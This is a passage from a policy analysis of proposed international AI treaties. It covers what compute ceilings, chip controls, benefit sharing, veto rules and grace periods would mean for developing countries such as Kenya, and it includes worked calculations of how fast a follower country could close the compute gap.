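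China also has a commercial interest in equal access. In August 2025 its models drew about 6% of visits to the main chatbot sites, compared with 93% for American ones, according to an analysis by the research institute RAND that Lean cites. Chinese companies would gain customers from more open markets and chips from an end to unilateral controls. Cai and Guan, whose university published their study for the Shanghai conference, praise Beijing's initiatives but acknowledge that developing countries worry about becoming dependent on Chinese technology.

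The offer still has value, because a clinic in Kenya gains from a free Chinese model whatever Beijing's motives are. But China has been arguing for access while its companies trail the American leaders and need foreign users, and its draft export list of October 2026 suggests that it too will restrict technology it considers strategic. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, China would hold one of two vetoes. Developing countries would then depend on China to keep speaking for them once it was an insider with a lead to protect.

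### What opinion surveys have found

Surveys suggest that many people in developing countries want AI regulated, but no large survey has included a question about a treaty like those under discussion. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters wanted international laws. Nearly three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with about two in five in rich ones.

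The online survey covered about a thousand people in each country. Only about 41% of Nigerians use the internet, according to Cai and Guan, so it misses most of the population there. The people it reaches are probably better educated and more likely to use AI already.

The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, India, Indonesia and Brazil, how much they trusted particular governments to regulate AI effectively (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). In India 89% trusted their own country to do it, and in Indonesia 74% did. Across all 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, the two countries that would initially control Scher and colleagues' treaty. However, more than half of the countries were rich, and Africans may think better of both powers.

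High trust in one's own government to regulate AI is consistent with the demand for a say in making the rules. But the answers may reflect general confidence in the government more than any view about AI, since only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans told Pew they had heard or read a lot about it. Someone who trusts the Indian government to regulate AI might support or oppose an agreement that gave up India's right to train large models.

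### What climate experiments suggest about fair burdens

The closest test of whether unequal duties make an agreement more popular comes from research on climate change. In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed about 8,500 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany pairs of hypothetical agreements and asked which they preferred. They randomly varied features such as the cost to households, how countries divided that cost and how many countries took part, so they could estimate how much each feature changed support.

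People strongly preferred cheaper agreements. They also cared about fairness, and preferred agreements in which rich countries paid more than poor ones, or each country paid according to its emissions, over agreements in which only rich countries paid. This is awkward for supporters of grace periods, because it suggests that voters in rich countries accept a lighter duty for poor countries more readily than the full exemption that a grace period gives.

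People's ideas of fairness also tend to suit their own country. In *A Fair Share* (2013), Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues asked Americans and Chinese people to choose among rules for dividing the cost of cutting emissions. People in each country tended to favour the rule that cost their own country least. If the same is true of AI, Kenyans might consider a ten-year delay fair while Americans might consider two years generous.

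*Majority Support for Global Redistributive and Climate Policies* (Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch, 2025) analysed surveys of 40,680 people in 20 countries, including India, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa, and found strong support for global climate policies that would move money from rich countries to poor ones. Support in poorer countries is unsurprising because they would receive the money, but many people in rich countries supported the policies too. The result suggests that money could make an AI treaty more popular, but it is little evidence about whether extra time would.

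These studies are a poor guide to AI in other ways. They mostly varied who pays and how much, not when a duty begins. People answering a climate survey know roughly how a higher fuel bill would affect them, but few Kenyans could say what they would lose if nobody in the country were allowed to train a very large model. A government may also sign a treaty that its public dislikes or reject one that its public would have accepted.

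The danger also differs from that of climate change, since a poor country that cuts its emissions late adds only a little to global warming. People who believe that one badly designed AI system could kill everyone might think it reckless to exempt poor countries from an AI treaty, even if the exemption seemed fair. People who think the danger is exaggerated might see no reason for the treaty at all. Researchers could test this by showing people in Kenya, India and Brazil pairs of AI treaties with different deadlines, funding and voting rules, and telling some participants more about the danger than others.

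## What proposed AI agreements offer countries without frontier AI

The best-known proposals for AI agreements offer poorer countries some combination of chips, access to models and money, but not extra time to comply. A survey about a treaty with later deadlines for these countries would therefore have to use a hypothetical one.

Of the six proposals discussed here, only the draft by Scher and colleagues, which sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, is written out article by article as a treaty. The Secure Chips Agreement, which Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University describes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would build on American export controls by making chip sales conditional on safety standards.

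In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe a model they call NPT+. A few major powers would keep the most powerful AI, agree on norms for using it, deny it to everyone else and compensate the countries they excluded. The three political scientists think it is too soon to tell whether this would work better than verified limits on all countries or a single international monopoly.

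*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) calls for the United States and its democratic allies to lead. In Hatz's summary of the plan, members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits broadly, and jointly withholding essential inputs from non-member states.

The last two proposals are further from being agreements. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a plan for American national security. According to Hatz, it would deter any rival's bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it, make the United States more competitive, and keep dangerous AI from rogue actors. The Manchester Compact is a British proposal, and governments have yet to negotiate its duties. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure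 of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

| Proposal | Who must comply | Who decides | What countries without frontier AI get | Later deadlines for them | How the limits end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | All members, with sanctions or force possible against others | The United States and China at first, each with a veto | Chips under supervision | None in the articles on training and chips | No date; the council must agree |
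| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Countries that want the best chips in quantity | Participating states, relying on an international agency | Chips after certification, and some benefit sharing | None; compliance comes first | A country regains access when it complies |
| NPT+ (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Excluded countries do without; the major powers accept norms of use | The major powers | Compensation, and perhaps online access to models | None | No end described |
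| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Members regulate their own AI; others lose inputs | The United States and democratic allies lead | A share of the benefits | Not among the three commitments | Not among the three commitments |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Nobody by treaty; threats deter rivals | Each power for itself | No benefit among its three parts | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Manchester Compact | Countries that sign | Open; the G20 would negotiate | "Beneficial use", still undefined | Open | Open |

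### Joining, refusing and leaving

Kenya could do a lot of useful AI work as a member of the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. Suppose a team in Nairobi took an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and trained it further on one billion tokens (word fragments) of Swahili medical text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 4% of the treaty's monitoring threshold, and sixteen H100s could finish the job in about seven hours. The draft limits further training of older models, but only above 10^23 FLOP.

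A new African-language model trained from scratch with 10^23 FLOP would also be legal, but under close supervision. The developer would have to hand over its code, open its training data to the treaty's technical staff and use only methods on an approved list. It would then need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, either of whom could refuse. A Californian company would face the same two inspectors, but one of them would represent its own government, and no Kenyan inspector would have a say over its training.

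The draft lets companies keep running their existing models but gives Kenya no right to use them. Under its article on testing, members do not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The technical body could allow training above the ceiling for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine, but the United States or China could veto this. Kenya would at least not have to contribute to the regular budget, which the council's members would pay.

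Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, countries that refused to join would be denied AI chips. Members would also need authorisation to sell them any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in ordinary smartphones. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the drafters mention cutting that off too. If an outsider seemed to be building superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb them. The Secure Chips Agreement would cover far fewer chips. Belfield reports an estimate of less than one in 400,000.

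A country leaving the AI treaty would have to give a year's notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then surrender or disable every chip cluster larger than sixteen H100s. The rules could change after Kenya had joined, because amendments take effect when the council agrees to them, whereas an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Kenya could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore its recommendations.

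These terms strongly support the complaint that other countries would make the rules. They are weaker evidence that the rules would protect the leading countries' position, because the training ban would bind American companies too. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan.

### Duties first, chips later

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets the same deadlines for every member. Each has 120 days to find its larger chip clusters and move them into declared facilities, and must then update its inventory at least every 90 days. Kenya might manage this more easily than the United States because it has far fewer chips to find.

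Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would require a country to have its regulation in place before it could import the best chips in quantity, whereas the Montreal Protocol let developing countries keep using CFCs while they prepared to give them up. If Kenya needed five years to set up a regulator and satisfy the agency, its companies would wait five years for a large data centre of their own. They would have some warning, since Belfield expects that building the institutions could take decades.

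An appendix to Scher and colleagues' paper comes closest to offering a delay. It describes a sequence in which the United States and China start with declarations and exchanges of information, then test inspections on each other before the full treaty begins. Other countries would have lighter duties in the meantime and might draw on pooled AI resources. However, Scher and colleagues call this sequence hypothetical, and the ceiling at the end of it would apply to all members at the same time. The United States and China would also have settled how inspections work before most other countries had to accept them.

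The drafters want no exemptions because other developers could catch up quickly. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A ten-year grace period for that developer's country would therefore defeat the treaty. Kenya is much further behind, so exempting it would be safer but also less useful to Kenya.

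Deciding which countries qualify would be difficult too. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) use the World Bank's definition of low- and middle-income countries, which covers those with a national income per person of $14,005 or less in 2023. China was just below that threshold, so a grace period based on it would have exempted one of the two leading AI powers.

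Other drafts may include later deadlines, since the literature extends beyond these six proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also lists a scheme for developers to pause together and a framework convention on global AI challenges. A framework convention usually sets general aims and leaves specific duties to later agreements, so it could easily accommodate separate timetables. Governments dealt with the ozone layer this way, through the Vienna Convention of 1985 and then the Montreal Protocol.

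So far, the idea that countries should have different duties has come mainly from outside these proposals. The Fudan researchers suggest "phased governance pathways", and the Southern civil-society networks appeal to differentiated responsibilities. Neither group has turned the idea into a schedule for a compute ceiling.

### What countries could receive, and who could take it back

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to widen and speed up other countries' access to what AI produces. They distinguish three approaches: sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, or the money AI earns, including through ownership of AI companies. Some of these approaches leave the receiving country much more dependent than others.

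Access to a model through a website or programming interface creates the most dependence, as Washington's order on Fable 5 showed. Open weights create less, though the receiving country still needs someone else to publish the next model.

How much control a country gains from donated computing power depends on the form it takes. If Kenya receives free hours in an American data centre, the owner can cut off access at any time. If it receives chips, it can keep running them, but they will be out of date within a few years and it will need the supplier again. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, even a country that holds the chips could lose the use of them, because the monitoring methods it permits include devices that would let the council disable chips remotely if it could not verify how their owners were using them.

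Know-how is the hardest benefit to withdraw, because an engineer who has learned to train a large model keeps that knowledge if relations between the countries worsen, though she may leave for a job in the United States. Dennis and colleagues include technical talent and information about training methods among the resources that countries could share. But the same knowledge could help someone build a dangerous system, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit much of the research that improves training methods.

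A country that receives money can choose what to buy, but an annual grant depends on the donor's next budget. A stake in an AI company lasts longer. Suppose a fund for developing countries owned 1% of a company worth $1 trillion, and the company paid out 2% of its value each year. The fund would receive $200 million a year. That is more than the Multilateral Fund has spent in an average year to protect the ozone layer, but only about three cents per person in the developing world. A 1% stake would give the fund almost no control over what the company built, and the company's home government could freeze the payments.

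*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives the Windfall Clause as an example of deliberate sharing. O'Keefe and others proposed the clause in 2020 as a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output. At that threshold, now more than $1 trillion a year, Kenya could wait a long time for a payment or never receive one.

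Dennis and colleagues note that rich countries may share the benefits of AI to win allies, open markets for their companies or get other states to enforce export controls. They warn that a powerful government could use the benefits to press a weaker one into policies against its interests. If Kenya's hospitals relied on a free American model, for example, Washington could threaten to withdraw it unless Kenya removed Chinese equipment from its phone network. Such leverage might encourage a government that wanted allies to share, but a government that wanted technological independence would see it as a good reason to refuse the offer.

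The benefits that are safest to give therefore tend to create dependence. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an NPT+ regime could let the excluded countries use models through programming interfaces without obtaining them. They think the regime's appeal depends partly on whether countries can enjoy AI's benefits without receiving the technology or its riskier inputs. That may be possible for medical advice or translation, but it would be much harder for a country that wanted to build its own AI industry.

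Some kinds of help avoid the problem. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals, which they consider promising and low-risk. A better internet connection in rural Kenya, for example, would remain useful whichever country supplied the models, and it would not help anyone exceed a compute ceiling.

Neither NPT+ nor Scher and colleagues' draft states how much any country should receive. The draft sets exact numerical limits on training, but its preamble refers only to "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also combined precise duties with vague promises. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) find that AI governance as a whole is short of systematic mechanisms for sharing benefits.

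Compensation would not remove the hierarchy. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who take the NPT+ model seriously, write that it "would entrench the divide between great and small powers", and that there is probably no way to avoid this if only some nations may hold the most powerful AI. They add that the cost of developing AI has already left small nations at the mercy of large ones, and that this will probably continue whether or not a treaty makes the distinction official. On that view, NPT+ would give legal form to an existing divide and might also prolong it.

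Hatz's review gives the same warning about clubs of advanced states but cites Emery-Xu and colleagues for it, so the two are not independent evidence. The review covered only English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, which probably leaves out many critics in the countries a club would exclude. Its main conclusion is more favourable to the nuclear comparison: it can be useful as a warning even where the two technologies differ.

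### Who could end the limits

Whether a treaty makes a hierarchy permanent depends partly on how the treaty can end. None of the treaties that Finke surveyed, on subjects from nuclear weapons and warships to the climate, sets conditions for ending the treaty entirely. Several had end dates, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1995 and the 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals and was to run for 15 years.

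A right to exit can free a country from unequal terms, but it can also remove limits that protect the other members, as happened with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain or the United States. Any member could end the treaty for all members from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan resented the ratio and gave notice in December 1934, in time for the first possible date. The unequal limits ended after 14 years, and a naval arms race followed.

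Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has unlimited duration. They suggest conditions for lifting its limits, including expert agreement on how to control superintelligence and strong safeguards against misuse, but the duration clause doesn't include them. A country such as Kenya could not demand a higher ceiling by showing the council that the conditions had been met. Both the United States and China would have to agree, so either could keep the limits in place on its own.

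Finke warns that somebody may work to keep an agreement in force after AI development has become safe. For example, a company earning a good income from its existing models would benefit if newcomers were still barred from training rivals. Companies eager to build larger models, on the other hand, may try to end the agreement early by meeting its conditions on paper without reducing the risk. Finke therefore looks for conditions that reflect the actual danger and that members can verify, while leaving states some control over their own decisions and following past treaties where possible.

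These aims conflict. Everyone can tell when a fixed period has ended, but the date doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in preparing society is a better guide to the danger, but governments will find it harder to agree on whether there has been enough. As a compromise, Finke recommends that the first agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the ceiling. If members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

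A time limit on the treaty would make permanent limits on AI less likely, because the leaders would need a new agreement to keep the limits in place. Under a treaty with no end date, they could keep them by refusing any change. Excluded countries would benefit from a time limit only if they had a vote. Finke assumes that China and the NATO members sign, which leaves out India and all of Africa. None of the tests for a good condition concerns fairness to countries without frontier AI.

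Another of Finke's terms could preserve the leaders' advantage. Members could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred, such as a latecomer outside the agreement buying enough chips to train a model at the limit. Finke chose four months partly to give the leaders time to leave and stay ahead of the latecomer. There is a safety argument for such a clause, since signatories may fear a less careful newcomer. But if India were the latecomer, it could not count on the ceiling to hold the leaders back while it caught up, because its progress would give them a reason to withdraw.

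Excluded countries could instead ask for the ceiling to stay where it is until the promised chips, money or model access have arrived. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments may want to deal with concentrated power and unemployment before lifting the limits, and a treaty could add delivery of this help as a further condition. That would resemble the Montreal Protocol's link between poor countries' duties and the help they receive. It would hurt the leaders only if they wanted the ceiling raised, and the higher ceiling would still favour whoever had the most chips when it took effect.

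### Two votes or many

Scher and colleagues argue that no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, and that the council's membership should reflect their power. They also want the rules to adapt quickly, which they think is easier with a small council because fewer governments have to approve a change. The council could admit others later, and they have in mind states with great power or particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands, home of ASML, might qualify on that basis, but Kenya would not.

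Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear historical example of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missile defences in 1972, but the defences barely worked then, and the United States left the treaty once they began to look viable. Major powers more readily accept rules against the spread of a technology, because those rules strengthen their own position. If this is right, they might never agree to a treaty that gave Kenya an equal vote.

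The argument from power is stronger than the argument from speed. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the head of the technical body make urgent changes to the compute limits for up to thirty days without waiting for the council, so a larger council would not slow those changes down. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft borrows its surprise inspections, has a council of 41 countries from every region. If a member demands such an inspection, the council has twelve hours to stop it. Governments agreed to that deadline for a council of 41, but no member used the procedure in the convention's first quarter-century, so nobody knows how well it would work in a crisis.

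The drafters also say that their council emulates the board that oversees nuclear inspections. That board has 35 members, including African, Asian and Latin American countries, so it is a precedent for having a council but not for having one with only two members.

Critics can accept that Washington and Beijing need a veto and still object to them having the only votes. Dennis and colleagues want low- and middle-income countries represented in all AI governance decisions, including those on risk. If Washington and Beijing alone design the benefits, they will probably offer whatever requires the least sacrifice and is easiest to withdraw. The Soviet Union could wreck the Baruch Plan by refusing it, but Kenya could not stop an AI treaty that way, so the case for giving it a vote rests more on justice than on what the treaty needs to survive.

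A treaty could set different voting rules for raising and lowering the ceiling. Giving more countries a veto over lowering it would be risky, because a single government could block a response to a new danger. There would be less risk in letting more countries vote on raising it, since the limits would stay in place if members disagreed. The treaty could require approval from the United States, China and a majority of developing countries for any increase. The ozone fund already requires separate majorities of rich and poor countries for its spending. Developing countries still could not force the leading AI countries to end the limits, but they could refuse a higher ceiling until those countries had delivered what they promised.

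## Whether a grace period would close the gap: worked calculations

A vote on the ceiling is most useful to a country that can train models large enough to reach it. How soon a latecomer can do so depends on how much computing power it starts with and how fast that grows. The simple model below illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

Suppose a follower's largest training run uses F operations, and that number grows by a factor of f each year. The follower reaches C operations after ln(C/F) / ln(f) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the number of times F must be multiplied by f to reach C.

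### Catching up with leaders who have stopped

If the leaders stop at 10^26 FLOP and the follower is at 10^23, which sixteen H100s can perform in about ten weeks, the gap is a thousandfold. Ten doublings make 1,024, so a follower that doubles its compute every year catches up in about ten years. At fourfold annual growth it needs five years, and at 1.5-fold growth it needs 17.

Real growth rates cover much the same range. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. For the largest Chinese models, it grew 2.9-fold a year from late 2021, based on Epoch AI data up to January 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading public-sector machines grew 1.9-fold a year. A government that never raised its budget could still buy more computing power each year, because the performance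 a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023.

| Follower's growth each year | Basis for the rate | Years to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | Frontier language models | 4.3 |
| 4× | Assumed | 5 |
| 2.9× | Largest Chinese models | 6.5 |
| 2× | Assumed | 10 |
| 1.9× | Public-sector supercomputers | 10.8 |
| 1.5× | Constant budget, better chips | 17 |
| 1× | No new chips | Never |

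Growth need not be this smooth. The Indian government's AI programme has a budget of $1.25 billion over five years, according to ORF Middle East, part of an Indian think tank. At the price Scher and colleagues quote, that would buy 40,000 H100s, which at peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. India could therefore match the halted leaders' compute if it spent the whole budget on chips. African AI start-ups, by comparison, have raised $803 million since 2019.

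If the leaders don't stop, and quadruple their compute every year while the follower doubles its own, the gap doubles every year, and a thousandfold gap becomes about a millionfold in ten years. Fourfold growth is realistic for now. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about eight times India's five-year budget.

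But fourfold growth probably can't last a decade. After ten years, a training run would be a million times larger and, even if chips kept improving at the present rate, would cost nearly 20,000 times as much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that the top companies' growth could slow to the chip industry's rate once they are using most of the supply. Chip sales, measured in computing power, now grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate the thousandfold gap would reach about 9,000-fold after ten years.

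A follower that cannot buy chips stays where it is, so if the leaders have stopped too, the gap remains a thousandfold. China is a partial exception because it makes some chips itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% through 2028 if it must rely on Chinese-made memory. That shortfall is a severe handicap in a race, but it would matter little under a halt, because Huawei's 2026 output, equal to about 880,000 H100s, could in principle perform 10^26 operations in under two days. Kenya makes no chips, so a refusal to sell would hold it back in either case.

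### What an exemption from the ceiling is worth

Under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a follower that starts at 10^22 and doubles every year would take 6.6 years to reach the limit. A ten-year exemption from the ceiling would therefore have no effect for the first 6.6 years. After that, the follower could train models that nobody else may train, and by the end of the ten years it would have passed 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit.

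So the exemption has no effect until the follower reaches the ceiling, after which it lets the follower exceed it. Changing the growth rate changes only the date. A follower growing at the Chinese rate of 2.9-fold a year would reach the ceiling after 4.3 years and finish the decade at about 4 × 10^26, close to the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI gives for the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4. A country with a constant budget would need eleven and a half years to reach the ceiling, and its exemption would expire 18 months before then.

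*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals that set a strict limit: one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The doubling follower would take ten years to reach 10^25 and nearly 17 to reach 10^27.

A government that bought 400 H100s for about $12 million could reach the lowest ceiling in a month. It would then have to stop or use its exemption to go further.

A defender of grace periods might suggest letting latecomers exceed the ceiling, but only up to the size of the leaders' existing models, arguing that if those models are safe enough to keep running, a Kenyan copy of one should be safe too. But the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. On that estimate, a 10^26 run in five years would be worth about 240 such runs today. The treaty would therefore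 have to restrict latecomers to the old methods as well as the old size, and inspectors would have to check both. That might work, and Kenyan engineers would learn a lot from it. But if Kenya only wanted to use such a model, it would be far cheaper for the leaders to give it a copy.

### Duties a country could safely postpone

A delay makes more sense for licensing and reporting. The doubling follower would spend its first 6.6 years in the range where the draft treaty requires approval for each training run. Suppose a Kenyan team owns 400 H100s, trains one model a year and waits three months for each approval. If the chips last five years and stand idle while the team waits, each wait wastes about 5% of their price, or roughly $600,000. Postponing the approval rule would save that money and the cost of the paperwork. It would do little to narrow the gap, because compute that doubles every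 year grows only 19% in three months.

Postponing inspection is riskier. If nobody checked on those 400 chips for a year, they could be used for a run about twelve times the limit. A treaty could excuse Kenya from writing reports and setting up a licensing office while foreign inspectors still counted its chips, preferably with the leading countries paying.

### Better methods, copying and older models

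The calculations so far have treated compute as the only thing that determines capability. Better training methods and data also raise it, and estimates of how fast they improve vary widely. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models catching up with an earlier frontier.

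The models that leaders already hold would lose their advantage fairly soon if everyone could use new training methods. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the 10^24 ceiling allows. A new model trained at the ceiling would match it after 2.7 years if methods improve tenfold a year, 5.7 years if they improve threefold, and nine years if they improve twofold.

However, the draft treaty's ban on much of the research behind those methods would keep the old models valuable for longer. There is a strong safety reason for the ban. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past innovations could have been developed under various compute limits, and concluded that limits alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. *The Closing Window* points out that if methods keep improving, governments will have to lower the ceiling.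 If they cut it to a third of its level each year, the doubling follower would reach it after only 2.6 years, at about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, much sooner than under a fixed ceiling. Exempting latecomers would also become dangerous sooner.

Latecomers may also gain less from new methods than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend heavily on scale. Earlier work estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over a decade, but for very small training runs it could be as little as twentyfold. Epoch AI cautions that the 2025 paper extrapolates a long way from small experiments.

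Followers can also copy stronger models, for example by training their own models on the stronger models' answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that this shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. If copying cut the compute a follower needed by four-fifths, a follower that doubled its compute every year would catch up 2.3 years sooner.

Copying slows as the follower gets closer to the leader, because there is less left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind a leader that halts. If the gap starts at 100 points, the follower at first gains about 17 points a month, 13 of them by copying and the rest from its own research. When the gap has shrunk to 50 points, copying adds fewer than 7 a month. Catching up takes about 12 months instead of six.

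Gan took the six- and twelve-month figures from a published scenario, so they are not measurements. They still show why exempting a close follower would wreck a treaty. If the grace period covered China, a leader that halted would be overtaken in about a year. Gan also finds that the time needed to catch up shrinks as compute grows. After two years of a joint pause, a follower that broke the agreement would need less than six months.

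AI that speeds up AI research would probably favour the leaders. They could run more copies of the best models as researchers, and Epoch AI expects this to widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. If the leaders' methods improved tenfold a year and the follower's fivefold, the effective gap would double every year even if nobody's chips changed. A limit on training would not prevent this if the leaders already had models good enough to do the research. A treaty could order them to delete such models, but *The Closing Window* warns that a government may be unable to prove to others that it has destroyed every copy.

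### Companies that move to exempt countries

These calculations assume that the follower grows at its own pace, but a foreign company could bring in its chips all at once. The World Bank calls computing power "highly tradable across borders", and ByteDance already uses data centres in Malaysia. If an American company moved 40,000 H100s to Kenya, the largest training run on Kenyan soil could go from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP in about a month once the data centre was working. A Kenyan developer that doubled its compute every year would need 13 years to make the same increase.

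Kenya's gap would have closed on paper, but the company would own the model, and Kenya would get some rent, taxes and jobs. The ceiling would have moved the work to another country without benefiting the treaty's members.

Most companies would probably choose a richer exempt country with more electricity. Saudi Arabia would be an obvious candidate if it qualified. Epoch AI says a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which would leave eight years of a ten-year exemption. In three months at peak speed, such a centre could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations, ten times as many as training Grok 4 took.

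A treaty could limit the exemption to locally owned developers, but a foreign company could license its methods to a local partner. Home governments could also forbid their companies to exceed the ceiling anywhere. That would be more effective, although individual researchers could still resign and move. *The Closing Window* raises the worry that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. A grace period would give exempt countries years to do so legally.

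### Four designs compared

Suppose the leaders hold models trained with 10^26 FLOP, new training is capped at 10^24 and the follower starts at 10^22. The leaders' old models then used 10,000 times as much training compute as the follower's. With no treaty, if the follower's training compute doubled every year while the leaders' grew 2.5-fold, the gap would be about 93,000-fold after ten years.

| Design | Follower's largest run | Gap with the leaders | Effect on safety |
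|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year delay alone | 10^22 without new chips; 5 × 10^23 on a constant budget | 10,000-fold or about 190-fold | Ceiling holds unless foreign companies move in |
| Ten-year delay with a right to buy chips | 10^25 if it doubles every year | Tenfold | Follower breaks the ceiling after 6.6 years |
| Common ceiling with shared compute | 10^24, within a year or two | None in new models; hundredfold with old ones | Ceiling holds |
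| Five-year limit that lapses unless renewed | 3 × 10^23 when it lapses | About 300-fold in trained models; 30,000-fold in what each could train next | Protection may end while the danger remains |

Under the first design, all the improvement comes from the leaders' halt and the follower's purchases. The delay has no effect in either case because the follower never reaches the ceiling.

A right to buy chips helps only a country that can pay for them. If compute per dollar improves by 49% a year, the follower would have to increase its spending 19-fold over the decade to double its compute every year. India might do that, but Kenya would find it very hard. Because this design closes most of the gap for countries that can afford it, it is also the most dangerous of the four.

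Shared compute helps poor countries more than any other option that stays under the ceiling. A centre with 4,800 H100s, running at peak speed, could carry out about 150 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year, or roughly one for every developing country. The chips would cost $150 million at 2025 prices, not much more than the ozone fund has spent in an average year. In practice, chips run well below peak speed, and developers use far more compute on experiments than on their final runs, so the cost might be five or ten times higher. Ten times higher would be $1.5 billion, about two weeks of Anthropic's current spending on compute. The centre's host could still cut Kenya off, and the leaders would keep their advantage in older models unless the treaty also gave members copies of them.

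The fourth design follows Finke's suggestion of a first agreement lasting five years. During that time, the follower gains on the leaders' old models, but the leaders can keep buying chips to serve their customers. If their computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, they could train a model of about 10^28 FLOP soon after the limit lapses. The follower would then be 30,000-fold behind, the same as without a treaty. Finke also expects developers to use the final years to prepare if they think the members won't renew. Similarly, in Gan's model, a follower that races ahead during a three-year pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and, less than four months later, still reaches the final milestone first.

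A treaty could preserve the follower's gains by limiting the leaders' chip purchases as well as their training runs. In this example, the gap would then be about 300-fold when the limit lapsed, though the leaders' customers would have spent five years competing for the same chips.
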